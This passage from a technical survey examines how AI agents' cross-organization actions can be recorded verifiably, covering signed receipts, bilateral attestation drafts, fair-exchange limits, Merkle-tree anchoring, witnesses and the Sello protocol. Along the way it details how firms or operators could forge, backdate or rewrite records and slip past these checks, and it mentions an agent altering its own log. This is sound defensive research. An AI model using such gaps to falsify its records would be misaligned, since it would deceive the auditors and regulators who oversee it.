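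Otte and colleagues measured how fast a computer could create 25,000 records with both parties on the same device, which left out network delays. The slowest of three personal computers created 210.3 records a second for the first 1,000, but only 18.1 a second over the whole run. The researchers think the slowdown came from searching a growing database for each party's latest block. An agent that buys components would rarely need 18 records a second, though a service that answers thousands of agents might. De Vos and colleagues later ran a complete trade, which includes several TrustChain records, between two Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. The trade took 493 milliseconds, with the transfer of assets simulated as instant.

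### Agents that run in parallel

In the original design, A could not add a new block until B had signed the previous one. A hostile B could therefore hold up all of A's business by delaying its signature. De Vos and colleagues solved this by splitting the shared block into two parts. A adds its own part immediately and can start an order with C while it waits for B.

A still has only one sequence of block numbers. Suppose two copies of A's purchasing agent run at the same time with the same key, and both see that the latest block is 19. One signs an order to B as block 20, and the other signs an order to C as block 20. Both orders are genuine, but together they meet the definition of double-sign fraud, so A's trust score falls to zero. The copies therefore have to take turns, for instance by getting their block numbers from one shared sidecar.

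A could instead give each copy its own key and chain, so that each copy can number its own blocks without waiting for the others. Iftode's draft includes delegation, in which A signs a statement allowing the holder of another key to act for it, and the holder signs with that key to accept. A delegation lasts at most 30 days and can be limited to certain kinds of transaction.

The draft divides A's trust score equally among the active delegates, so ten copies would each start with a tenth of it. If anyone records fraud by one copy, A's own score also falls to zero, even if A has already revoked that copy's authority.

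### An agent restored from backup

A server failure can make an honest agent look fraudulent. Suppose A's server fails after A records its order to B as block 20, and A restores a backup that ends at block 19. A now has no record of that order, so it records its next order, to C, as block 20 too. B and C then hold different versions of block 20, both signed by A, which look exactly like an attempt to hide the order to B.

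The draft does not mention backups or provide a way to clear a fraud record after an honest mistake. Before signing anything, a restored agent could ask its recent counterparties for the latest blocks they have from it. B would return block 20, and the agent could continue from there. It would not recover block 21, because the approval was an audit block that only A had stored.

Skipping ahead to a number that is certainly unused, such as 1,000, would avoid the conflict but lower A's score. PeerReview allows gaps in the numbering, but the integrity calculation in the 2026 draft stops at the first gap. If A had 19 good blocks before the gap and added 81 after it, A's integrity would be 19% and would keep falling as the chain grew.

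B can make a similar mistake when a message is lost. If B's agreement never reaches A and B's software signs a new one, it will have signed two different agreements to the same proposal. B's software should instead resend the stored block 57.

### Replacing a key without losing an identity

Organizations replace keys regularly, and also when they suspect a key has been stolen. In TrustChain the public key is the party's identity, so a new key would normally start with an empty chain and no reputation. In Iftode's solution, called succession, the party uses the old key to sign a proposal that names the new key, and the new key to sign an agreement. Other participants then count interactions under the old key toward the new key's score.

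Both keys belong to A, so these signatures prove that the new key continues A's identity, not that two parties agreed. B should keep a copy of both half-blocks, because an arbitrator who knows only A's new key may otherwise be unable to connect A with an order A signed with the old key.

Succession works only while A still has the old key and nobody else does. If A loses it, nobody can sign the proposal. A thief who copies it can name their own key as the successor. Iftode describes no recovery procedure for either case and does not tell verifiers to reject blocks signed with the old key after the change. Succession also doesn't help an agent that has lost its place in the chain after being restored from a backup, because the proposal needs the next number in the old chain.

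### Receipts that one key signs twice

Some products use the word "bilateral" for a receipt with two signatures from the same key. In *Building Bilateral Receipts for AI Agent Actions*, Shotwell describes Gate, a product he built that checks an agent's actions against a written policy. Before an action, Gate hashes the request and signs its decision to allow or refuse it. Afterward it hashes the result and signs again, and the second signature also covers the first. Anyone with Gate's public key can check both signatures.

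This detects changes by people who don't have the private key. In Shotwell's tests, altering a field such as the decision or the policy's hash invalidated the signature. But the tests didn't include re-signing the altered receipts, which the key's holder could do.

Suppose A runs Gate and wants to change its recorded order to 100 units. Someone at A hashes a request for 100, signs a new authorization, then hashes a matching result and signs that too, and both signatures are valid.

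Gate also links its receipts in a chain, but A stores the chain on its own machine and can recompute it. The chain uses HMAC, a type of keyed checksum, so an auditor can't verify it without the secret key.

The two signatures also do not prove when Gate made its decision. Shotwell writes that the first signature proves Gate checked the policy before the action, but A could produce both signatures after the action and put an earlier time on the first. If B had received the authorization before delivering the components, B could confirm that the authorization existed by then, but B has no part in Gate's receipts.

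Using two keys doesn't prevent forgery if one party controls both. If A gave Gate a second key for the second signature, A would control both keys and could forge the receipt just as easily. The same problem would arise if A and B both used a hosted TrustChain service that kept their private keys, because the service could sign a false order and a matching agreement without either firm's knowledge.

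## Bilateral attestation between organizations, and what happens when one side does not sign

In TrustChain, B's agreement proves that B signed the order for 1,000 units, but not what B did next. B might have shipped the components, turned the order down or passed it to a manager. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes an exchange in which B also signs a record of the outcome. Steven Mih of Action State Group posted the current version of this Internet-Draft on July 19, 2026, and it expires on January 20, 2027. Like the drafts by Sharif and Iftode, it is an individual submission, not a standard.

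Businesses already send each other signed receipts for electronic messages, using standards such as AS2 and AS4. Mih points out that these receipts prove a message arrived but not what an agent then did about it.

### The four moves

Mih calls each signed statement an attestation. A's order would go through four moves:

1. A signs a request that contains a hash of the order, a nonce, the time, B's name and a validity window, which is the period during which the request counts.
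2. B verifies A's identity and tests the order against fixed constraints, such as a credit limit. B does this where the action would take effect, for instance just before the warehouse software releases the goods, and not when the message arrives.
3. B signs an action record with the hash of A's request, the result of every constraint and the outcome. The possible outcomes are executed, blocked, denied, timeout, errored, deferred, expired and escalated.
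4. Each party signs an acknowledgment that it received the other's statement.

B may sign only one action record per request, so it can't use a single request from A to justify two shipments.

An acknowledgment confirms only receipt. If B records that it shipped 1,000 units and A counted only 900, A can acknowledge the record and dispute the number in a later, linked record. If acknowledging meant agreeing, A would have to withhold its signature whenever it disagreed, and the records would be least complete in the cases that end in a dispute.

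### Refusals and the constraints behind them

Suppose B refuses the order because it exceeds A's credit limit of €25,000. B signs a record with the outcome "denied" and the failed constraint, and A acknowledges it. Mih treats this as a completed exchange. If A later misses a production deadline and claims that B never answered, B can produce A's acknowledgment. B can also show an auditor that its credit check works. A has proof that it placed the order and that B refused it. A supplier can also use such records against A, to prove that A keeps sending orders that break the supplier's rules.

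The action record must also contain a hash of the whole set of constraints, including their parameters. Suppose B ships the order despite the limit and A doesn't pay. Someone at B could then raise the limit to €50,000 in B's software and tell B's insurer that the order had passed the check. But the hash in the signed record would not match the altered constraints.

B must report every constraint in the set as passed, failed, or not evaluated, with a reason, so that it can't report only the favorable results. To detect a missing result, a checker needs the set as well as its hash. Mih writes that anyone with the hash can detect one, but the hash doesn't reveal how many constraints the set contains.

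Mih recommends, but does not require, that B include a hash of the data each constraint used, such as A's unpaid balance that morning. Without it, B could later claim that its software had seen a different balance. Even with all these hashes, "pass" is only B's statement, because a hash of the rules doesn't prove that B's software applied them.

### The party that stops signing

When two parties exchange signatures, one has to send its signature first. The other may then refuse to send one back, leaving the first party unable to prove that the two agreed. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) rejects a simple exchange of signatures for this reason.

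The table shows what each firm could prove if Mih's exchange stopped at different points. It assumes that B ships the goods and that the signatures arrive in this order.

| Last signature sent | What A can prove | What B can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A's request | That A wrote the request | That A asked for 1,000 units at €40 |
| B's action record | That B received the request and says it shipped the goods | Nothing more |
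| A's acknowledgment | Nothing more | That A received B's record |
| B's acknowledgment | Almost nothing more, because B's record already contains the hash of A's request | Nothing more |

Suppose A notices that afternoon that it needs only 100 units. If B has not signed yet, A can phone and ask for a correction, but B has A's signed request for 1,000. If the market price has fallen to €30, B has a reason to sign quickly and hold A to the €40 price. If the price has risen to €50, B can stay silent and sell the components to someone else, and A can't prove that B ever received the request. The validity window limits how long B can wait, but the draft has no message for withdrawing the request.

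If B has shipped the goods and signed its record, A may refuse to acknowledge that record. This gains A little, because B still has A's signature on the quantity. A missing acknowledgment hurts B more if B declined the order, because B then has only its own signed statement that it did so. A can claim that it never received an answer and kept waiting for the components.

Adding a signed acknowledgment of the acknowledgment wouldn't help, because someone would still have to sign last.

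### Why messages alone cannot guarantee both signatures

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. An exchange has strong fairness if an honest party never gives up its item without receiving the other's, whatever a dishonest party does. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, summarizes a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve strong fairness on their own.

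The proof starts from the assumption that a fair protocol exists. Because the protocol must end, there is some round $n$ in which A first has enough information to have B's signature. B distrusts A, so B takes part in round $n$ only if it already obtained A's signature in an earlier round $n'$. But B could then have stopped after round $n'$, when it had A's signature and A could not yet prove anything. This contradicts the assumption that the protocol is fair.

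The setting for this result, as Pagnia and colleagues describe it, has several assumptions:

- Messages always arrive unchanged, but nobody knows how long they will take.
- A dishonest party can stop at any time or send nonsense, but can't forge signatures.
- A signature is useful only as a whole, so half of one is worth nothing.
- The two parties have no third party that both trust.

*Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that even on a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, the parties need someone they all trust beforehand for a fair exchange. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) states Even and Yacobi's result for deterministic protocols, which involve no random choices. Randomized protocols can come close to fairness, but they need many messages and usually assume that both parties have similar computing power.

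Two honest firms can still complete Mih's exchange every day. But when one firm wants to stop, no redesign of the four moves could guarantee the same result unless the firms also bring in a third party.

### A third party for disputes only

The simplest third party collects both signatures, checks them and passes each to the other side, but every transaction has to go through it. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a protocol that needs the third party only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. They call it optimistic because it assumes most exchanges will go well.

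Suppose A and B have agreed on the text of the order and both trust a notary service. The protocol then has four main steps:

1. A sends B its signature in encrypted form. Only the notary can decrypt it, but A also proves to B that the encrypted data contains a valid signature.
2. B checks the proof and sends A its own signature in the same form, with a proof.
3. A checks B's proof and sends its signature unencrypted.
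4. B sends its signature unencrypted.

If B stops after step 3, A asks the notary to decrypt the signature from step 2. If A stops after step 2, B gives the notary its own signature and receives A's in return. If B never answers step 1, A asks the notary to cancel the exchange. The notary records the cancellation and will refuse any later request from B to decrypt A's signature. If B has already gone to the notary, A receives B's signature instead of a cancellation.

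With this protocol, A could still get out of the mistaken order by cancelling the exchange, as long as it has not yet sent its signature in step 3 and it reaches the notary before B does. A can no longer cancel once B has its unencrypted signature.

In the proof in step 1, B spot-checks A by asking it to open a random selection of encrypted test values. A dishonest A has about a $2^{-40}$ chance, or one in a trillion, of passing 40 rounds. For one common type of signature, the messages for each proof come to about 4 kilobytes, and each party needs fewer than 2,000 multiplications of large numbers. Asokan and colleagues consider this practical. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* criticizes the heavy computation that fair signature exchange requires, and notes that such protocols don't support the signature scheme used by the blockchain Ethereum. The overhead would hardly matter for an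 order worth €40,000, but it might for thousands of small calls between agents.

Asokan and colleagues assume that the notary is always honest and eventually answers. The notary must also keep a record of each cancelled or completed dispute, in principle forever. A notary that secretly worked for B could give A's signature to B and refuse to help A.

### How the draft labels an unfinished exchange

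If B doesn't sign, the Mih draft has A keep its signed request and attach one of three labels. The draft doesn't try to guarantee both signatures.

| Label | When it applies | What A still needs to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `delivery_unconfirmed` | A sent the request but cannot confirm that it arrived | That A sent the request at all |
| `counterparty_timeout` | The request arrived, but B did not sign within the validity window | That the request arrived, and when |
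| `countersign_refused` | B explicitly refused to sign | That B refused |

The difficulty is in the third column, where A could invent a refusal by B. A writes the label itself, and the draft doesn't require B to sign anything when B refuses to countersign.

Mih uses "orphan" for a signed statement with no match from the other side, and recommends anchoring it with an outside log. He writes that an anchored request with one of these labels is evidence that A made the attempt. But anchoring proves only that the request existed by a certain time. A could anchor a request without sending it to B, then blame B when a production deadline passes.

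The labels also cover only the case where the performing party doesn't sign. If A never acknowledges B's record, B has no label of its own, although Mih says elsewhere that a party can anchor an unacknowledged statement with a "timeout marking".

The optional relay, which stores and forwards messages and issues signed delivery receipts, would give A better evidence. It can't read the messages, and it must anchor hashes of its receipts so that others can check whether it has issued conflicting ones. Mih recommends that B's software sign for delivery too, which would let A prove that the request arrived without relying on the relay's honesty.

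The relay passes A's signature on to B without waiting for B's, and it can't decrypt anything to replace a missing signature, so it is not a notary in Asokan and colleagues' sense. With a relay, A can prove that B received the request and did not reply, but A still has no action record from B.

B's silence is also hard to interpret. Asokan and colleagues criticize earlier protocols with time limits because a long limit leaves one party waiting and a short one exposes the other to cheating. If A allows ten minutes and B's server is down for fifteen, an honest B gets a `counterparty_timeout`. A limit of a week would let B see how the price moves before deciding whether to sign.

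*Fairness in Electronic Commerce* distinguishes strong fairness from weak fairness, in which the parties gather enough evidence during the exchange to restore fairness in a later dispute. Mih's draft aims for weak fairness. Pagnia and colleagues warn that a lawsuit is expensive and that in most countries it is unclear what proof a court would accept. Mih suggests that repeated failures to sign should harm a party's reputation. That may deter a supplier with many small customers, but B might accept the damage once to escape a large order at a bad price.

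### Signing before or after the action

The two firms could also agree that B won't ship until both have signed the terms. The table compares this with shipping first and signing afterward.

| | Both sign, then B ships | B ships, then both sign |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | At least one more exchange of messages, or hours if a person must approve | None before shipping |
| Availability | The order waits if either firm's signing service is down | Shipping continues, but the record may remain unfinished |
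| Evidence | Proves the terms both firms accepted, but not that B shipped | Can include what B says it shipped, but a firm that regrets the deal can withhold its signature |

Mih's exchange combines the two. A must normally sign before B acts, so B has A's terms before it spends money on the order. B's action record and both acknowledgments come afterward, when either party may have a reason not to sign. A could also ask B for a signed acceptance before shipping. This would settle the price and quantity early, so a later refusal to sign would affect only the report of what happened.

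The optimistic protocol suits that early acceptance, because the parties have to agree on the texts before they exchange signatures. It can't guarantee B's report of the shipment, because B writes that report only after shipping, and the notary can't decrypt a signature that B never gave anyone.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the action. For a €40,000 order of components that take days to arrive, an extra minute doesn't matter. If the other side's signing service worked 99.9% of the time, an agent making 1,000 evenly spaced requests a day would have about one held up each day. That may be acceptable for payments, but it is a nuisance for a weather forecast.

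Waiting also rules out partners whose software can't sign. Mih lets B serve such partners if B's policy explicitly allows it, but the draft forbids B to treat a missing signature as permission to proceed without one. B signs its own record and marks it as reduced assurance, so nobody can mistake it for one that both parties signed. A dishonest partner might pretend its software can't sign, to avoid leaving proof of what it asked for. B could limit the damage by accepting unsigned requests only for small amounts.

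### When both parties sign something false

Two signatures prove what each party stated, but both statements may be wrong. Suppose B's warehouse packs 900 units, but its software reports 1,000 and B's agent signs a record for that number. A's agent checks the record against the delivery note, which came from the same software, and signs a statement that the full order arrived. Both signatures are valid and neither firm has lied, but someone has to count the units to find the error.

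The firms might also collude. B could ask A to sign a €40,000 order for components that don't exist, so that B can borrow against the invoice. The request, the constraint results and the acknowledgments would all verify. To check the order, a bank would need evidence from outside the arrangement, such as confirmation from the carrier that supposedly moved the goods, or a record of a payment from A that didn't go straight back. An anchor could reveal that the firms created an order in June and backdated it to March, but not that an order they anchored in March was fictitious.

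The signatures can still help once someone discovers the falsehood. B can't later claim that it reported 900 units, and A can't deny having confirmed the full order. This assumes that the keys belong to A and B, which Mih leaves to others to establish.

### What the draft leaves open

Mih has not yet specified how to write any of the four kinds of statement as data. Two programmers who followed the draft could therefore write software that can't read each other's requests. A future version must use the same canonical form as Sharif's format and name the hash function. Until then, Mih recommends that developers document the form they use and treat any difference from their partner's as an error.

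The draft also doesn't choose the authorities that vouch for an organization's key or say how to replace a stolen key, though it forbids relying on a key just because the other party presented it at first contact. It mentions deadlines for anchoring but doesn't set any. If B subcontracts part of the order to firm C, B and C can create their own record, but the draft leaves the rules for linking it to A's to a later version. Mih has no complete way to stop outsiders from reconstructing a firm's customer list from its anchored records.

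The draft names no software that implements the exchange and reports no tests. It also gives no evidence of how often lost messages or slow servers would leave honest firms with orphaned requests, which would affect how suspicious an orphaned request should seem.

### A2A-ForensicTrace, a tested design with one signer

A related system has test results, although only one party signs its records. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a way to preserve records of agents that communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for finding other agents, giving them tasks and receiving results. The method is meant to let investigators check the records later without access to either organization's systems.

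The software collects messages and other observations from a run, and the links between them, such as which request led to which result. It hashes each item, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. A signer on the recording side signs the root together with a hash of the complete file. The verifier checks the signature and the hashes before looking for signs of an attack, and rejects the file if either check fails.

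Alshammari and colleagues tested six kinds of suspicious behavior:

- an agent that imitates a trusted one
- an agent that uses an ability it hadn't declared
- requests that circulate endlessly between agents
- a flood of unfinished tasks
- a visit to a forbidden web address
- a result with script-like content that nobody had made safe

Each kind had 20 suspicious runs and 20 harmless ones, 240 in total. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose one permitted action in each run. All the services ran on one laptop.

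The verifier reported the expected problem in all 120 suspicious runs and no problem in the 120 harmless ones. Every signature and root passed verification. Checking a file took a median of 1.61 milliseconds. In a separate test, the median rose from 0.46 milliseconds for 10 hashed items to 30.85 milliseconds for 1,000, so verification would rarely slow down an investigation.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than 240 runs might suggest. For each kind of behavior, the model chose the same action in all 20 suspicious runs, and the same action in all 20 harmless ones, so the test covered only 12 distinct situations. The researchers designed both these situations and the rules for recognizing them. They also did not systematically test whether the verifier detects files altered after signing. The hashes and signature should reveal such changes, but these runs mainly tested whether the verifier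 detects suspicious behavior in unaltered files.

Neither of the two communicating agents signs the file. Alshammari and colleagues assume that the recording software and its signer are honest, and state that the system can't detect events missing from the recording or false records that agree with one another. If A ran the recorder for its order to B, A could rewrite the file and sign it again, as could anyone who keeps a log and holds its only signing key.

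## Receipts and log heads published outside both parties: Sello and Agent Flight Recorder

A2A-ForensicTrace depends on one honest recorder. Bilateral signing removes that dependence, but it works only if A and B do not collude. Suppose selling more than 500 of these components at a time requires a license, and neither firm had one. In June a regulator asks both firms for their records of the March order, and they agree to claim that it was for 100 units. A writes and signs a new order with a March date, and B signs a matching agreement. Each firm then recomputes and re-signs every later entry in its log and deletes the originals.

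The regulator finds the same quantity in both logs, two valid signatures and two unbroken chains. The log heads that the firms exchanged in March would expose the change, but only A and B have them. The regulator needs a log head from March that neither firm can change or discard. Anchoring can supply one by recording a log's head with an outside time-stamping service, public log or blockchain.

### What an anchor reveals, and from when

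Suppose A's log head after B's confirmation was e852, and A anchored it that afternoon. In June the regulator recomputes the chain up to the same entry and gets 5a07, so the log A handed over is not the one A anchored. If a former employee then produces an old copy of the log with an order for 1,000 units, and recomputing that copy's chain to the same entry gives e852, it is the version A had in March.

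The anchor would not help if A and B had agreed on the false quantity before lodging it. As Brömme points out, an anchor does not show whether the software recorded the event accurately.

The firms could also keep two logs from the start, one with an order for 1,000 units and one with an order for 100, and anchor both. Mih, who also wrote the bilateral attestation draft, acknowledges in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, that whoever keeps an anchored log may also keep others. The regulator would need to know beforehand which log is A's official one, for example because a license or an insurance contract names it.

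The firms can still change entries written since the last anchor. If A lodges a head every ten minutes, at 14:00 and 14:10, and places the order at 14:02, the firms have eight minutes to replace it without contradicting any anchor. According to Mih, the longest possible window for such changes is the interval between checkpoints plus the time the outside party takes to confirm one. An agent that takes one action a second writes 600 entries in ten minutes.

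This window is little help to a firm that decides to lie only after the regulator writes to it in June. It matters more when someone notices a mistake at once, or when an agent alters its own record within seconds. Brömme therefore suggests anchoring high-consequence actions immediately and batching routine messages.

An operator might also skip an anchor at a convenient moment. Mih's draft requires operators who publish checkpoints to declare the maximum interval between them, so that outsiders can notice a missing one. It also forbids them from presenting entries after the last confirmed checkpoint as better protected than an ordinary local log.

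### Merkle trees

A log head covers every earlier entry, but to check the order against the head of a hash chain, the regulator needs at least a hash for every entry between them. A2A-ForensicTrace uses a Merkle tree, which makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs up to a single root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Their example has seven entries, numbered here from 1 to 7:

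```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

The letters are hashes. The log computes them as

$$\text{leaf} = H(0 \parallel m) \qquad \text{node} = H(1 \parallel \text{left} \parallel \text{right})$$

where $m$ is an entry. The different first bytes, 0 and 1, stop anyone from passing off a pair of joined hashes as an entry.

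Suppose A's order is entry 4. To prove that it is in the log, A gives the regulator the order and an inclusion proof, which here is the three hashes c, g and l. The regulator hashes the order to get d, hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h to get k, and hashes k with l. If the result equals the anchored root, the log contained exactly this order. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and A doesn't have to show the regulator any other entry.

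A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version. When the log had four entries, its root was k. To connect k to the current root, the log's operator supplies l, and the reader hashes k with l. If the result matches the current root, nobody has changed the first four entries. If the older version had only three entries, the reader needs c, d, g and l, because the old root was the hash of g and c, and d was added later. For a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

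### A log that shows two versions, and witnesses

These proofs work only if everyone sees the same root. The operator of a public log could show each reader a different tree, much as A could keep one history for B and another for its bank. Every inclusion proof would still verify against the root its reader had received. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can get around their auditing in this way, and conclude that readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

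Later systems add witnesses, independent parties that co-sign the log's root. A witness remembers the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that the witness made this check. Readers can require a minimum number of these signatures, called a quorum.

With five witnesses and a quorum of three, two conflicting versions of the log would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. But with a quorum of two, the log's operator could show one version to two witnesses and the other version to two more, and no honest witness would notice.

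Mih applies the same idea to a log that stays on A's machines. A sends out only a small signed checkpoint, which contains the number of entries, the current tree hashes and the hashes from the previous checkpoint. A witness must check that the previous hashes match the last checkpoint it accepted from A. If they don't, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone changed the log. An honest firm that lost its latest entries and restored an old backup would also fail this check.

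A witness that A runs does not count. An ordinary time-stamping service counts only partly, because it confirms that a checkpoint existed but doesn't compare it with the previous one. Witnesses receive only hashes, so A or B still has to produce the order for the regulator.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires on October 15, 2026, gives the outside party a larger role. The agent's operator signs each record, and an independent custodian keeps the chain, checks its numbering and returns a signed receipt. The custodian must reject any record that the operator's software captured more than five minutes before submitting it. In June, A could still submit a record of an action dated March, but the record's capture time would have to be in June.

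If the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and readers who rely on that custodian alone won't notice. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system. Each additional independent witness makes collusion harder, but no number of witnesses can rule it out.

### Time-stamping services, transparency logs and blockchains

A time-stamping service signs a hash together with the time and returns the result as a token. A transparency log, the kind of public log described above, adds the hash to its tree. A public blockchain stores the hash in a block that many independent computers copy. The cost ratings in the table come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who compared these options on paper but did not test them against one another.

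| | Time-stamping service | Transparency log with witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the regulator must trust | The service, not to sign false times | Enough witnesses, not to sign two versions | The network as a whole, to keep running and not to replace settled blocks |
| Delay | One request and reply | Often seconds, longer if the log adds entries in batches | Until the block is final, which can take minutes |
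| Cost | Low | Low | Medium |
| If A and B hide the anchor | The regulator may never learn of it | The regulator can search the log | The regulator can search the chain, if it knows A's account |

A log's delay depends partly on its witnesses. In *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a mailing-list discussion, developers weigh designs with delays of about 1 second and about 10 seconds.

The last row matters most against collusion. If A received a token for the order in March, A can delete it in June and show the regulator nothing. But A can't get a token dated March for the new version, so a regulator who required a token from the time of each order would still catch the firms. If the regulator doesn't require one, a public log or blockchain is safer, because A can't remove the old entry.

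Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This helps when the eventual reader is a regulator that neither firm had thought about. But the reader still has to know which blockchain account belongs to A, and someone has to keep the records behind the hashes. An insurer could get much the same protection at lower cost by naming a transparency log in the policy.

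### Sello, in which the called service signs

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, May 2026) describes Sello, a protocol that publishes whole receipts in a transparency log. Sello is meant for an owner who doesn't fully trust the agent or the company that runs it. Suppose A pays a hosting company to run A's purchasing agent, which calls B's ordering system. B's system can report what it received without relying on the agent or the hosting company.

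Figuera compares this with Apple's network for finding lost objects. A tag on a bag has no internet connection, but passing iPhones send encrypted reports of where they detected it, which only the tag's owner can read.

With Sello, the order would go through these steps:

1. A's agent sends B the order with an authorization token, a signed permission that contains A's public encryption key and can list the logs to use.
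2. B checks the token's signature, then accepts or refuses the order.
3. B writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, a hash of the order, a hash of B's reply, and the result: success, error or denied.
4. B encrypts the receipt with A's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. B sends it to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. To find its receipts, A hashes the token and searches the log for that hash. A then checks the inclusion proof and B's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

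The signed token carries the encryption key because, if the agent supplied it separately, a compromised agent could give B a different key and A would be unable to read the receipts. Figuera searched the existing token standards and found none that carries an encryption key for this purpose.

The receipt contains only a hash of the order. If the hosting company has the only copy of the order's text, A learns that B accepted something but may have to guess the quantity. B could add the quantity in an optional field.

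Anyone who reads the log can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, so a competitor might count A's orders from B without knowing what A bought.

Sello also limits what someone can do with a stolen signing key. A thief with B's key can put any date in a receipt but can't change when the log added it. When B reports the theft, readers reject receipts that the log added after the reported revocation time and keep accepting those added earlier. The thief can still forge receipts until B notices.

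Readers look up B's public key in a file that one organization signs. They may keep a copy for up to 24 hours, so a revoked key could keep working for a day. Figuera describes the file as a temporary arrangement.

### One independent signature, two signatures, and two keys with one owner

A Sello receipt doesn't include A's signature on the order, so once B has seen A's token, B could publish a receipt for an order that A never placed. Sello therefore protects A against its own agent and host much better than against B. In the original dispute over whether the order was for 1,000 or 100 units, the arbitrator would have a statement from B that was fixed at the time, but no evidence that A agreed to it.

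Relying on one signature also avoids the problem of fair exchange, because B doesn't have to wait for A's signature. The agent needs no signing key, so a compromised agent can't sign anything.

Signet, an open-source tool for signing agents' tool calls, uses two keys. According to willamhou, in *5 things missing from your AI agent audit logs*, the agent signs the request, then the server signs a receipt that includes the request, the response and the outcome. If A held the agent's key and B the server's, this would be bilateral signing.

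In the developer's sample deployment, however, one proxy starts with both keys on one machine. Signet requires a different key for each role, but this doesn't prove that the keys have different owners. Prismer-AI, which publishes the software, recommends the server's signature for users who "control both sides". An organization that controls both sides could re-sign a changed order in both roles, as with Gate's receipts.

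The table compares the three arrangements. For Signet, it assumes the sample deployment.

| Question | A and B each sign | Sello | Signet with both keys in one proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can B invent an order from A? | No | Yes, once B has A's token | Only if B runs the proxy |
| Can the agent's operator rewrite the record alone? | No | No | Yes, if it runs the proxy |
| Can A and B rewrite it together? | Yes, unless they anchored it | They can't remove the published receipt | Yes, unless they anchored it |

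Figuera lists Signet as lacking a signature from the called service, although the same paper describes the Signet server signing responses with its own key. Whether Signet has such a signature depends on who holds that key. The developer also overstates what the signature proves, claiming that it is invalid if the server reports "executed" and the agent saw "failed". Changing the outcome after signing would invalidate the signature, but a server that signs a false outcome still produces a valid one.

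Signet keeps its hash-chained log on the user's machine and doesn't publish it. It can export the log with the public keys and a summary of the chain, so someone else can verify the records months later. Like any checkpoint, this export helps only if A sends it to someone else before changing the log.

Sello does better against the collusion in June. B's March receipt stays in the log, and if the firms publish a new one for 100 units, the log dates it to June. But the regulator can't read either receipt without A's private key, which A may say it has lost. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator's key as well as the owner's, but nobody has built this extension.

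### What the Sello benchmarks measured

Figuera tested Sello on an Apple M2 laptop. The headline figures come from ten runs of 1,000 receipts each, after a warm-up.

| Measurement | Median | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| B creates a receipt | 0.45 milliseconds | 1.53 milliseconds |
| A verifies one receipt | 0.28 milliseconds | 1.03 milliseconds |
| A verifies receipts in a batch, each | 0.32 milliseconds | Not reported |

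Each signed and encrypted receipt takes up 467 bytes, however long the order is, because it contains only hashes of the order. A could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processing, and they would take up about 47 megabytes, not counting the inclusion proofs. A service that answers 1,000 calls a second would use 45% of one processor core to create receipts. That load is noticeable for a busy service whose calls need little computation, but trivial for B.

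The test used a mock log inside the same program, so it left out network delay and the time a real log takes to add an entry. Figuera proposes that services reply to the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the log, but this opens a gap like the one between anchors. B could accept the order and then decide not to publish the receipt, and A would have no inclusion proof to show that the receipt existed.

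### The limits of Sello, and the proposed remedies

The table lists the main limits of Sello that Figuera acknowledges, what the paper suggests for each, and what each suggestion would leave unsolved.

| Limit | Proposed remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An action that reaches no service produces no receipt | Chosen services issue a receipt every few seconds, even without a call, so that a silence is suspicious | The operator can block these messages too, and they don't reveal what the agent did on its own machine |
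| A service colludes with the operator | Compare receipts from several services involved in the same action | Many actions involve only one service |
| The log withholds some matching receipts | The log signs a statement that its list is complete, the owner downloads the whole log, or services use several logs | The downloads are expensive, and services that use several logs must send each receipt more than once |
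| No service issued Sello receipts as of May 2026 | Legal duties, payment that depends on a receipt, or higher prices for services that issue them | None of these incentives existed |

For the order, a receipt from B alone would be weak evidence against a conspiracy that includes B, so the regulator would again need a receipt from an outsider such as the carrier.

A may not notice when a log withholds receipts, because the ones it returns all verify correctly. If 20 receipts exist and the log returns 10, A has 10 valid receipts and no sign that the others are missing. Receipts can also be missing from the results when the log is honest. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index arbitrary fields, so searching for a token's hash may need extra software that is itself incomplete.

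A service can also publish a second receipt for an event that happened only once. Figuera tells owners to treat receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service within the same second and have the same token, action and hashes. A service can evade this rule by changing the time on the second receipt by a few seconds. The rule would also count two genuine, identical orders placed within the same second as duplicates, unless B's replies differed, for instance because each included its own order number.

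Despite these limits, the receipts would be a useful check on an agent's own log. If the log contains an order to B for which B published no receipt, A knows that either the log is false or B failed to publish.

### Why a service would issue receipts

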